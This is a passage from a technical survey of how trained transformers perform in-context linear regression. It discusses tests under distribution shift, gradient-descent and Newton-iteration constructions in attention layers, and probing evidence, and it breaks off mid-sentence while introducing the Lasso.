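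A chart of the model's distances from dMMSE and ridge regression should also show the distance between those two predictors. On training tasks, they nearly agree once the prompt is long, so short prompts distinguish them better. On new tasks, long prompts distinguish them well, because ridge regression keeps improving and dMMSE can't. Wurgaft and colleagues combine the distances into a score that runs from 0 at ridge regression to 1 at dMMSE. The raw distances are still necessary, because a model far from both could score 0.5.

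The labels should also contain some noise, because the dMMSE formula divides by zero when they are exact. Even with noise, the exponentials can become too small for the computer to represent. Subtracting the largest exponent from every exponent first avoids this without changing the weights.

With a list of training tasks of intermediate length, a model can resemble ridge regression early in training and dMMSE later, so we need measurements throughout training, spaced more closely at the start. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest error on new tasks would bias the test towards ridge regression. The curve can also flatten before the model has finished learning, because many training schedules reduce the learning rate to zero. A second run with twice as many prompts and the same list is a better check of whether the model has settled. If the longer run brings the model closer to dMMSE, the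 model was still learning to retrieve at the end of the first run, even if its error on new tasks was low.

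## Testing on data unlike the training data

In the previous section, every new task came from the same Gaussian as the training tasks. In a harder test, the inputs or weights come from a distribution the model wasn't trained on. The least-squares formula doesn't depend on any training distribution, so we can calculate its prediction for any prompt and see where a trained model's prediction differs.

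### What the estimators should do

When the labels have no noise, least squares predicts without error once the examples span every direction the query can take. The size of the weights and the scale and covariance of the inputs do not affect this. If the inputs lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, least squares reaches zero error after 10 examples instead of 20.

Tripling the task weights triples every label. If a method predicts with a weighted sum of the labels, and the coefficients in that sum depend only on the inputs, its prediction also triples and its relative error stays the same. Least squares, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, gradient descent from zero and nearest-neighbour prediction all work this way. A model whose relative error rises when the task weights are tripled therefore does not exactly implement any of these methods.

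Scaling the inputs distinguishes between these methods. Scaling does not affect least squares or the neighbour rule. Tripling the inputs has the same effect on ridge regression as making the penalty nine times smaller. It also makes a single gradient step overshoot, because the prediction grows by a factor nine times as large as the right answer does. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, a step size tuned for ordinary prompts gives a normalised error of 0.34 on those prompts, about 42 on tripled inputs, and 0.86 on inputs cut to a third.

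### A model trained on all 20 dimensions

Garg and colleagues ran several of these tests on their trained transformer. In one, they drew each prompt's inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace and rescaled them to their usual average length. The model's error was 0.036 with 10 examples, 0.0014 with 20 and 0.00057 with 40. Its error with 20 examples on ordinary prompts was 0.02, so the model, like least squares, benefits from the smaller number of dimensions.

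With more than 10 examples, the inputs are linearly dependent, and Garg and colleagues take the low error as a sign that the model can handle such inputs. They contrast these prompts with the training prompts, but the model had already seen some dependent inputs in training because the early curriculum set most coordinates to zero. That earlier exposure probably doesn't explain the low error, since the test subspaces were not aligned with the coordinate axes and a model trained without the curriculum was about as robust.

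The model did worse when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. Garg and colleagues made the variance in the i-th direction proportional to 1/i², so the first direction had 400 times the variance of the last, and the first ten carried 97% of the total. The model matched least squares up to 10 examples, but then its error levelled off while that of least squares fell to zero. The model's error was still less than half that of the nearest-neighbour baseline in most cases.

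This plateau counts against the earlier suggestion that the model behaves like least squares with slightly noisy labels. With more than 21 examples, the error that label noise causes in least squares doesn't depend on the covariance of the inputs, so if the suggestion were right, the model would have reached its usual error of 0.0006 at 40 examples. Early-stopped gradient descent would produce such a plateau because it is slow in low-variance directions.

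Garg and colleagues also multiplied either the weights or all the inputs by a constant. These are the errors with 40 examples:

| Scale factor | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights scaled | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs scaled | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

Errors at different scales are easy to misread because tripling the weights or the inputs multiplies the variance of the labels by nine. If we divide the squared error only by d, always predicting zero gives an error of 9 instead of 1, and an error of 0.58 is about 6% of the variance of the labels. Even as a fraction of that variance, the model's error becomes about a hundred times larger when the inputs are tripled. A chart should divide the error by the new variance or show the error of always predicting zero at each scale.

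*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* suggests why changing the inputs might do more damage than changing the weights. It studies a simplified attention model whose prediction on a long prompt is roughly xᵀMΣw, where Σ is the covariance of the prompt's inputs and M is a matrix learned in training. The prediction is right if M is the inverse of Σ, so training fits M to the covariance of the training inputs. If the test inputs have a different covariance, M and Σ no longer cancel, and more examples don't help. Longer prompts do make the model less dependent on the distribution of training tasks, though. A deep transformer could adjust to each prompt's covariance, but the results of Garg et al. suggest that their transformer does so only in part.

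### Training on half of the space

Garg's model had trained on inputs and weights pointing in every direction. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) used the same architecture and 20 dimensions, but restricted either the inputs or the weights to a random 10-dimensional subspace during training. One model trained on restricted inputs and unrestricted weights, and another on unrestricted inputs and restricted weights. They tested both models on the training subspace, the 10-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it, and the full space.

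Both models did well in the training subspace and badly outside it. Least squares does equally well in two orthogonal 10-dimensional subspaces. When Hill and colleagues gradually mixed unfamiliar components into the inputs or the weights, the error rose gradually too. Training two or three times as long made no appreciable difference, and models trained on weights from 5-dimensional and 15-dimensional subspaces also failed outside them.

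A model trained on the full space can therefore handle inputs from a subspace, but one trained on a subspace can't handle the full space. Hill and colleagues conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules can't explain how transformers generalise.

They also examined the vectors that the network's final layer turns into predictions. For each prompt, they found the directions in which these vectors vary most. The top two directions were nearly the same across familiar prompts but changed from one unfamiliar prompt to the next. A statistical test based on this pattern accepted 94% of prompts from the training subspace and 19% of those from the orthogonal one. For a model trained on the full space, it accepted 91% and 93%, respectively.

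The pattern could help detect unfamiliar prompts, but we can learn little from it about how the model predicts. The final layer outputs a single number, so a trained network may well concentrate its last vectors in a few directions whatever method it uses. Hill and colleagues also report that prompts with the pattern have lower errors. They calculated this correlation over familiar and unfamiliar prompts together, so it may largely reflect the difference between the two groups.

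### The reply from the training prior

The transformer's failure on orthogonal tasks in the experiment with restricted weights doesn't show that it learned the training problem badly. If every training task lies in one subspace, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training data gives zero prior probability to tasks outside that subspace, so it would fail on the orthogonal tasks too.

When the weight vector lies in the subspace, the label depends only on the part of the input inside the subspace. With noiseless labels, the best predictor therefore projects the inputs onto the subspace and runs least squares on the result. It predicts training tasks exactly after 10 examples. On an orthogonal task, the labels are unrelated to the projected inputs, so the predictor fits noise. Its normalised error works out to 1 + 10/29, or about 1.34, with 40 examples, and 11 with 12 examples.

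Some of Hill and colleagues' results fit this account. On familiar tasks, their models' errors levelled off when the number of examples reached the dimension of the training subspace (5, 10 or 15). Ordinary least squares needs 20 examples, so the models were using information about the weights learned in training. Hill and colleagues also fitted a weight vector to the predictions of the model with restricted weights. The vector's component inside the training subspace had an average length of 0.35, and the component outside it 0.04. The ratio is more informative than the lengths, since a typical training task has a weight vector of length about 3.1.

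A sharper test would check whether the error on orthogonal tasks peaks near 10 examples. The Bayes-optimal predictor's error would peak there, but the error of a model that predicted something close to zero would not.

The reply has to be different when the training inputs are restricted to a subspace, because the weights still come from the full Gaussian. Ordinary least squares is then optimal on the training data and also works everywhere else. But other predictors do equally well on the training data and can give any output outside the subspace, and training does not favour least squares over them.

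This could go wrong at the network's first step, which multiplies each input by a learned matrix. Under plain gradient descent, every update to this matrix is a combination of training inputs, so the matrix's response to the unseen directions stays at its random initial values. Hill and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which can change this response, but the training loss doesn't guide the change.

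Hill and colleagues tested whether the model ignores the unfamiliar part of each input. If it did, it would match least squares on inputs projected onto the training subspace, with the labels unchanged. With 40 examples from the full space, this baseline has an error of about 0.67, because half of the variance in the labels comes from the missing directions and also acts as noise in the fit. On mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the transformer's errors did not match the baseline's, so the model wasn't just doing least squares on the familiar part of the input.

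The reply doesn't fully explain this mismatch. If the model responds arbitrarily to unseen directions, the unfamiliar part of each input could disrupt the whole calculation, but that explanation would fit almost any pattern of errors. A better test would be to project the unseen directions out of the inputs before they enter the network. If the model then matched the baseline, its response to those directions would be the cause of the mismatch, and its method could still be close to least squares.

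The reply does not justify the failures of Garg's model either. The weight vectors in its training tasks came from a Gaussian over the whole space, and with exact labels the Bayes-optimal predictor is least squares even for very unlikely weights. But the network only approximates this predictor, and training tests the approximation only on prompts that occur during training. The squared length of a training weight vector averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 6. Tripling a typical vector raises its squared length to about 180, which training would never produce in practice.

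Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, separate these two sources of error. They prove that, for tasks with outputs between −R and R, the error on a new distribution of tasks is at most

4R√((χ² + 1)E) + 2B.

Here E is how much worse the transformer does than the Bayes-optimal predictor on the training distribution, and B is that predictor's error on the new tasks. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much more often the new distribution produces certain tasks than training did. If training could never have produced some of the new tasks, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, but the model can still do well. For example, Garg's prompts with inputs in a subspace have probability zero under the training distribution, so χ² is infinite for them too, and the model did well on them.

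### How varied the training data must be

Some models do better on new tasks than the Bayes-optimal predictor for their training data would, so the training prior can't explain their performance. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, studied models trained on weights from one or two subspaces. They proved their results for a single layer of linear attention and found the same behaviour in GPT-2-style transformers.

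On long prompts, a linear attention layer trained on weight vectors from one subspace projects each new weight vector onto that subspace. If the new vector is at an angle θ to the subspace, the normalised error is sin²θ, or one half at 45 degrees. A layer trained on two orthogonal subspaces projects onto the space they span together, so it can predict well for weight vectors between the two subspaces, even though none appeared in training.

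The Bayes-optimal predictor would do worse on these intermediate tasks because it would assume that each task belongs to one subspace or the other. Linear attention generalises because it is too simple to select one subspace. A GPT-2-style model could be more selective, but Kwon and colleagues found that it generalised too. In one experiment, each training prompt used a multiple of one of three cosine functions, and the model had negligible error on mixtures of all three.

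Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the range of training tasks. They drew weight vectors of length 1 in 10 dimensions, all within a chosen angle of a fixed direction. They trained 12 models, with angles from 15 to 180 degrees, and tested each on vectors from the whole sphere, using prompts of 50 examples.

When the maximum angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well on tasks inside their training range and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well on all tasks, including those almost opposite the fixed direction. With noisy labels, the change came at about 135 degrees. In a separate experiment that restricted the inputs instead of the weights, the change was less clear and came at about 105 degrees.

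Again, the models did better than the Bayes-optimal predictor could. With a limit of 120 degrees, the training tasks closest to the opposite pole are 55 to 60 degrees away from the test tasks there. A predictor that stays within the training range would have a normalised error of at least about 0.9.

The sphere's geometry makes this less surprising. In 10 dimensions, the vectors within 120 degrees of a fixed direction cover about 94% of the sphere, so the models missed only a small part of it in training. But in 3 dimensions they cover 75%, and Goddard and colleagues found the change at about the same angle. The angle was also the same in models with 2, 3 and 10 layers, whereas the task-diversity threshold in the previous section depends on model size.

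Even the narrowest training range, 15 degrees, contains weight vectors that span all 10 dimensions, yet the model trained on it failed outside that range. Training on vectors that span the space is therefore not enough for these models to generalize across it. What the model learned about its training range did help on tasks within that range, where it beat least squares on short prompts.

Earlier studies had reported failures under distribution shift. Goddard and colleagues write that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) found, in *A closer look at in-context learning under distribution shifts*, that transformers failed when the input distribution changed. Goddard and colleagues suggest that the training inputs may not have been diverse enough. In *Pretraining data mixtures enable narrow model selection capabilities in transformer models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) changed the kind of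 function relating inputs to labels, and their models largely failed on new kinds even after training on several. This is a harder test, since a linear model can't be expected to fit a function that isn't linear.

### Wider training and its cost

Training on a wider range of scales helps a model generalise to new scales, but it can make the model less accurate on small values. Hill and colleagues trained one model on inputs multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, and it performed much better on unfamiliar scales than a model trained on a single scale. In Naim and colleagues' experiments on functions ax + b of one variable, models trained on larger inputs and coefficients worked over a wider range but were less accurate on small ones.

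They also measured how the error grows with the size of the coefficients. The table extends the earlier comparison between their 12-layer model and the three-neighbour rule by adding intermediate coefficient sizes and the error of always predicting zero. The model was trained on coefficients with a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of a and b in testing | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
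| Transformer | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Three neighbours | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always predicting zero | 2.19 | 19.22 | 33.94 | 52.23 | 199.31 |

The nearest-neighbour rule matches the transformer's error when the coefficients are about three times their training size. The transformer's error is then only 1.6% of the error from always predicting zero. This is fairly close to Garg's result for tripled weights, so the two experiments' results differ less than their conclusions do. At ten times the training size, the transformer's error is 37% of the error from always predicting zero.

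Naim and colleagues argue that if the models ran linear regression, their accuracy would carry over to larger values. Their failure on larger values is good evidence against exact regression, but they could still approximate regression within a limited range. A simple check is to divide all the labels in a prompt by ten and multiply the prediction by ten, which doesn't change the problem for a linear function. If a model then predicts well, its difficulty is with large numbers.

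### Non-Gaussian data

In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) replaced the Gaussian weights, inputs and noise with other distributions. Their transformers matched or beat least squares, ridge regression and regression that minimises absolute errors. The transformers did clearly better on prompts of up to about 30 examples when the weights came from an exponential distribution, which produces only positive values. The transformers and the baselines did about equally well when the inputs were skewed or were correlated from one example to the next.

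In the experiments on inputs, Cao and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same distribution. Despite the word "robust" in the title, these results therefore don't show that a model still performs well when the distribution changes between training and testing. A model can learn to exploit a distribution it has seen in training, while the baselines rely on different assumptions.

With exponential weights, for example, each weight has mean 1 and variance 1. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, least squares sets the part of the weight vector that the examples don't determine to zero. Using the mean weights for that part instead would halve the expected error. This is the estimator described earlier for Gaussian tasks with a nonzero mean, and it would have been a fairer baseline.

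A similar problem affects the tests on four of the five noise distributions, because their means aren't zero. The baselines have no constant term, so they can't account for the average noise, but the transformer can learn it in training. The fifth distribution, a Student-t with two degrees of freedom, is centred on zero but produces extreme outliers. With this noise, least squares and ridge regression didn't improve with more examples. The transformer did, and it also beat the methods that minimise absolute errors. This is the paper's best evidence that transformers can learn something more useful than least squares, at least for a kind of noise that may have been in their training data.

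### Expected and observed behaviour

The table gives normalised errors for exact labels. The third column shows how the best predictor for each model's training data would perform on the changed prompts.

| Change | Least squares | Best predictor for the training data | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of inputs 400 times larger in some directions than others | 0 from 20 examples | Same as least squares | Matches least squares up to 10 examples, then levels off |
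| Inputs confined to 10 of 20 dimensions | 0 from 10 examples | Same as least squares | 0.0014 at 20 examples, 0.00057 at 40 |
| Weights tripled | 0 from 20 examples | Same as least squares | 0.0278 at 40 examples |
| Inputs tripled | 0 from 20 examples | Same as least squares | 0.58 at 40 examples |
| Trained on inputs from one subspace, tested on an orthogonal one | 0 from 10 examples | Not determined by the training data | Large error |
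| Trained on weights from one subspace, tested on an orthogonal one | 0 from 20 examples | About 1.34 at 40 examples | Large error |
| Trained on weights from two subspaces, tested in between | 0 once examples span the space | Large error | Close to 0 on long prompts |
| Trained on weights within 120 degrees of one direction, tested opposite | 0 from 10 examples | About 0.9 at best | About as low as on familiar tasks |
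| One-variable functions with coefficients ten times larger | 0 from 2 examples | Same as least squares | About 0.37 |

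## Testing whether the model runs gradient descent

When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, Garg's transformer matched least squares at first and then levelled off. Gradient descent does the same if it stops early, so the model might be running a fixed number of gradient steps, perhaps one per layer.

Writing down suitable weights can prove that a transformer is able to run gradient descent, but we also need to know whether training finds such weights.

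### One attention layer as one gradient step

The simplest construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. It needs a single layer of linear attention. Each example enters as one vector eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query enters as (x, 0). The layer adds to each vector eⱼ the quantity

P Σ (W_V eᵢ)(W_K eᵢ · W_Q eⱼ),

where the sum runs over the k examples and P, W_V, W_K and W_Q are matrices that training can set freely.

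Let W_K and W_Q keep the input and erase the label, so that W_K eᵢ · W_Q eⱼ is the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ. Let W_V erase the input and flip the sign of the label, and let P multiply everything by η/k. The layer then changes only the labels:

yⱼ ← yⱼ − (η/k) Σ yᵢ xᵢ·xⱼ = yⱼ − ŵ·xⱼ, with ŵ = (η/k) Xᵀy.

This ŵ is the weight vector after one gradient step from zero. The query's label started at 0 and is now −ŵ·x, so flipping its sign gives the prediction.

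The layer also replaces each example's label with its residual, the label minus ŵ's prediction. A second layer with the same weights therefore computes (η/k) Xᵀ(y − Xŵ), the change a second gradient step would make. The table shows how the labels change for the earlier examples (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3, with the query (−1, 2) and η = 1.

| | First label | Second label | Query's label | Prediction |
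|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| After two layers | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

These predictions match the ones found earlier for one and two gradient steps.

### What training finds in a single layer

To see whether training reaches this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on prompts of 10 examples in 10 dimensions, with exact labels. On 10,000 new tasks, the layer had the same loss as one gradient descent step of the best size and made nearly the same predictions. The gradients of the two sets of predictions with respect to the query pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Both methods also got worse at the same rate when the inputs grew.

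The trained weight matrices also looked like the constructed ones once the researchers had corrected for scaling, which was necessary because multiplying P W_V by a number and dividing the product of W_K and W_Q by the same number doesn't change the output. After this correction, averaging the two sets of weights gave a model with the same loss. This is much better evidence than a match in predictions, because it concerns the computation itself.

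Two papers explain the result mathematically. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which weights minimise the training loss of one linear attention layer. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training reaches this minimum from a suitable random start, if its steps are infinitesimally small. For inputs with covariance Λ and training prompts of n examples, the trained layer predicts

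x · Γ⁻¹ (1/k) Xᵀy, with Γ = (1 + 1/n) Λ + (tr Λ / n) I.

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, with variance 1, Γ⁻¹ is the number n/(n + d + 1). This is the best size for a single gradient step, derived earlier from the error of averaging. The layer keeps the step size that suits its training prompts, even when the prompt length changes. A layer trained on prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions always uses 40/61, or 0.66, so its normalised error is about 0.12 even on an infinitely long prompt.

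A fair objection is that a single linear layer can learn only a narrow range of functions. Almost every sensible function it can compute has the form x · A Xᵀy for some matrix A, and so does one gradient step. Doubling every number in the prompt multiplies the layer's prediction by eight, so the layer isn't a fixed matrix multiplication, but training only had to find A. The result shows which A training finds, but we can't infer from it what a deep network with softmax attention would do.

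### Why skewed inputs slow gradient descent

Suppose the examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 0.1) → 0.3, so the true weights are 2 and 3. The matrix XᵀX has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, which measure how much the inputs vary along each coordinate. With η = 2, each step adds Xᵀ(y − Xw) to w.

The first step gives the weights (2, 0.03). The first weight is already right, but the error in the second shrinks by only 1% per step. After 100 steps the second weight is 1.9, and it takes 459 steps to come within 1% of 3. More than doubling the step size makes the first weight diverge, and even the best constant step size needs 231 steps to bring both weights within 1% of their correct values.

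Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix that compensates for these differences in scale. Here, multiplying the gradient's second coordinate by 100 gives the exact answer in one step. In the trained layer, the preconditioner is Γ⁻¹, which approaches Λ⁻¹ as n grows. Λ⁻¹ would undo the scaling completely.

With shorter training prompts, the layer compensates only partly. If Λ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and n is 40, Γ⁻¹ multiplies the second coordinate by 28 instead of 100. On a long test prompt, the layer recovers 95% of the first weight and 28% of the second, while a plain gradient step of size 1 recovers all of the first and 1% of the second. The trace term in Γ causes this shortfall, and Ahn and colleagues compare it to a regulariser that matters most when examples are few.

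Training sets one preconditioner for all prompts, as in the simplified attention model described earlier, whereas least squares in effect computes a new one for each prompt.

### Deeper linear models do better than plain gradient descent

Stacking K copies of the construction gives K gradient steps, but trained models with several linear attention layers had lower errors than K plain steps. von Oswald and colleagues matched them instead with a variant they named GD++, in which every layer also changes the inputs:

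xⱼ ← (I − γ XᵀX) xⱼ.

This shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. An eigenvalue λ of XᵀX becomes λ(1 − γλ)². In the example above, γ = 0.5 turns the eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 into 0.25 and 0.0099, so their ratio falls from 100 to about 25 and the next gradient step works better. With a separate step size and γ for each layer, GD++ matched a five-layer model's predictions almost perfectly. The model's weights were harder to match, and averaging them with the constructed weights now raised the loss.

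The fit of GD++ to the five-layer model is informative even if its changes to plain gradient descent were chosen to produce that fit, because GD++ has only ten adjustable numbers and the model has more than a thousand weights. Ahn and colleagues also give a reason to expect this particular algorithm. They proved that, for inputs that vary equally in all directions, GD++ corresponds to a critical point of the training loss, where the gradient is zero. A critical point need not be a minimum, but in their three-layer experiments the loss there was close to zero.

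The match with gradient descent is weaker for standard transformer components. One softmax attention head couldn't reach the accuracy of a gradient step. Two heads came much closer but still fell short. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, also reduced accuracy and agreement with gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that gradient-based learning can also explain in-context learning in standard transformers, which goes further than these results.

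### Matching layers to iterations

For a deep softmax transformer, a more practical test measures how quickly the answer improves from layer to layer. We freeze the trained network and fit a linear readout at each layer to turn that layer's vector at the query into a prediction. For each layer, we then find how many steps of gradient descent give predictions closest to the readout's. If each layer runs one step, this number should rise by one per layer.

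*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, by Fu and colleagues, compared the layers with gradient descent and with a Newton-type iteration. The latter computes the inverse of XᵀX by repeating

M ← 2M − M(XᵀX)M,

and predicts with the weights M Xᵀy. Each repetition squares the remaining error I − M XᵀX, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. It uses only multiplication and addition, which suits attention.

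Fu and colleagues found that the number of Newton iterations needed to match the transformer grew linearly with depth, by about three per middle layer. The number of gradient descent steps needed grew exponentially. They also proved that a transformer can run t Newton iterations with t layers plus a constant number more.

The comparison has to rest on the rate, because the two methods pass through the same answers. If M starts as α times the identity, t Newton iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵗ gradient steps of size α. A single layer's prediction therefore can't tell them apart. In the two-eigenvalue example, with α = 1, the second weight improves like this:

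| Newton iterations | Gradient steps with the same result | Error left in the second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 8 | 92% |
| 6 | 64 | 53% |
| 9 | 512 | 0.6% |

At three iterations per layer, each layer multiplies the number of equivalent gradient steps by eight.

Garg's results support the same conclusion. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, a high-dimensional approximation gives an error of at least about 1/(n + 1) after n gradient steps, even with the best step sizes that all prompts can share. For one step this is 0.5, close to the exact value of 0.51. For twelve steps it is about 0.08, but Garg's 12-layer transformer had an error of 0.02, which gradient descent would need about 49 steps to reach. With 40 examples, the same approximation gives a minimum error of about 0.0001 after twelve steps, lower than the transformer's 0.0006, so only the 20-example prompts rule out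 one gradient step per layer.

A fast rate doesn't single out Newton's method, though, because GD++ can be nearly as fast. If γ equals the step size and no eigenvalue exceeds 1/γ, the formula above implies that no new eigenvalue exceeds 4/(27γ). The next layer can then safely take a step 6.75 times as large, which is not far from the factor of eight. The experiments on linear attention and on softmax transformers may therefore have found related methods under different names. They do rule out plain gradient descent at one step per layer.

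### How the best match changes with depth

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* trained models of different depths on exact labels and tested which standard predictor each one resembled most. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

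It is odd for a shallow model to match ridge regression when the labels are exact, because the best penalty is then zero. One explanation is that the model has too few layers to finish an iterative calculation. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, ridge regression with penalty r recovers a fraction λ/(λ + r) of the weight, and n gradient steps of size α recover 1 − (1 − αλ)ⁿ. In the two-eigenvalue example, a penalty of 0.01 recovers 99% of the first weight and 50% of the second, while 69 gradient steps of size 1 recover 100% and 50%. Akyürek and colleagues compared their models with a single gradient step and with one pass of stochastic gradient descent, but not with dozens of full gradient steps, so the models they found closest to ridge regression may have been partway to the least-squares solution.

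The ridge construction in the same paper doesn't use gradient descent. The difficult part is inverting XᵀX + λI. Their construction starts from the inverse of λI, which is I/λ, and adds one example at a time. If A⁻¹ is the current inverse and u the next input, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse:

(A + uuᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹u)(A⁻¹u)ᵀ / (1 + uᵀA⁻¹u).

For the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3 with λ = 1, the inverse starts as the identity. The first input changes its rows to (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). For the second input, A⁻¹u is (0.5, 1) and the denominator is 2.5, so the rows become (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). Multiplying this matrix by Xᵀy = (5, 3) gives the weights (1.4, 0.8), the ridge solution found earlier.

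The trained models can't be using this construction as it stands. It needs several layers for every example, but models with eight layers match least squares on prompts of up to 40 examples. It also has to store a d × d matrix, which requires larger internal vectors than the trained models have.

### What a probe can find

Akyürek and colleagues used probes to recover Xᵀy, which became readable around layer 7, and the least-squares weight vector, which became readable around layer 12. As a control, they trained another transformer on prompts that all used the same weight vector, so it had no need to learn from the examples. Probes did much worse on that model, which suggests that the original network does something with the examples that makes these quantities easier to read.

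The probes provide little evidence about which algorithm the network runs. Gradient descent from zero, the Newton iteration and the ridge formula all use Xᵀy, and on exact labels all three can end at or near the least-squares weights. Finding Xᵀy first and the weights later is therefore consistent with all three.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the quantity, which may be a by-product, as in the digit experiments of Darade and Thorat. The probe may compute part of the quantity itself. The better probes here had a hidden layer, so they could combine information that the network keeps separate.

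An intervention would be more convincing. The experimenter could change the internal vector so that the probe outputs a different weight vector w′, and check whether the prediction moves from w·x to w′·x. If the prediction stays the same, the network isn't using the weight vector encoded at that location.

### Objections from language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results like these are weak evidence about language models. Their main objection is that the regression models train on exactly the kind of prompt used in the test, while a language model acquires in-context learning from ordinary text. Showing that some weights implement gradient descent, or that regression training finds such weights, doesn't show that language training finds them too. This objection seems right, and none of the experiments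 above refutes it.

Their arguments from the constructed weights are less persuasive. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, the construction of von Oswald and colleagues would have zeros in more than 99.99% of the entries of W_K and W_Q, while the real matrices contain far fewer near-zero entries. But rotating the coordinates of the internal vectors fills such matrices with non-zero numbers without changing any prediction, so counting zeros can't rule the algorithm out.

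Shen and colleagues also point out that GPT-J's weights kept changing late in training while its in-context accuracy on a news-classification task stayed about the same. They infer that no single set of weights can explain in-context learning. This rules out one fixed matrix, but many different matrices carry out the same gradient step, so the weights can change while the algorithm stays the same.

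The order of the examples provides a better test, because gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result in any order. If shuffling the examples changes a model's answer, the model isn't running exact gradient descent on all of them at once. Language models are sensitive to order, which Shen and colleagues measured in LLaMA-7B by putting eight demonstrations in ten different orders.

The same argument counts against exact least squares and ridge regression, which also ignore order. It doesn't count against stochastic gradient descent, which processes the examples one after another, or against a model that only approximates one of these methods. We should also expect order sensitivity in Garg's kind of transformer, because each position has access only to what came before it. In such a transformer, the first layer of the stacked construction would compute an early example's residual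 from very few examples and a late one's from many, so the second layer would no longer take an ordinary gradient step. Shuffling the examples takes little compute, so regression papers could report how much it changes the predictions.

### Trained models that divide

Gradient descent uses repeated multiplications and additions instead of division. A transformer can also divide, because layer normalisation divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Two papers from 2026 look for trained models that use this division to compute the least-squares formula directly.

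Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, studied lines with one input and an intercept. The least-squares prediction at x is

ȳ + (C/V)(x − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels. The construction has two layers. The first subtracts the averages. The second produces a vector of the form (V, ε, −ε, −V), where ε is a tiny number proportional to C(x − x̄). The standard deviation of these four entries is almost exactly V/√2, so normalising the vector divides ε by V, up to a constant.

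To check whether training finds this method, Hagiwara trained ten small models to output the least-squares prediction on prompts with 50 examples, with a penalty that pushed unneeded input and output weights towards zero. If a model divides by V in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalisation should correlate with 1/V across prompts. This correlation was above 0.9 in two of the ten models. It was only 0.51 in the most accurate model, which probably worked in some other way.

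The follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), excluded the query from the averages, which made the construction more accurate. Again two of ten models had correlations above 0.9. This time one of them, with a correlation of 0.97, was also the most accurate, with a mean squared difference from least squares of 0.000058.

Accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the method, because four gradient steps of the best size have practically the same error as the model (0.000061). One step has an error of 0.043, and Hagiwara argues that two layers are too few for enough gradient steps, so the model's small size may have led it to use the direct formula. A larger model might be able to take enough steps to avoid the division in that formula.

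The correlation is still indirect evidence. A more direct check would replace the normalisation's divisor with its average over many prompts and see whether the predicted slopes become wrong in proportion to V. This check is worth running on all ten models, because they seem to differ more in their internals than in their accuracy. Another model in the follow-up, with the same architecture and kind of training data, had an error of 0.00009 but a correlation of only 0.46.

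## Sparse linear regression and the Lasso baseline

On ordinary linear functions with exact labels, a transformer can at best match least squares. If most of the weights are zero, a method that uses this fact can do much better than least squares. To test whether a transformer learns to do this, Garg and colleagues drew 20 Gaussian weights for each prompt, set all but 3 randomly chosen ones to zero, and trained their usual 12-layer model on the resulting prompts.

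### Why sparse functions need fewer examples

Four noiseless examples are enough to recover the function. If we knew which three weights were non-zero, we could solve for them exactly from three examples, which give three equations in three unknowns. We don't know which three they are, but there are only 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 possible sets, so we can try them all. Every set fits three examples perfectly, but with probability one, only the right set also fits a fourth.

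Least squares needs 20 examples. With fewer, it picks the shortest weight vector that fits them, which usually has small non-zero values in every coordinate. Its expected normalised error after k examples is still 1 − k/20, because the earlier random-subspace argument holds for any weight vector, sparse or not.

Trying every set becomes impractical in high dimensions. Lasso, the standard alternative, chooses the weights that minimise

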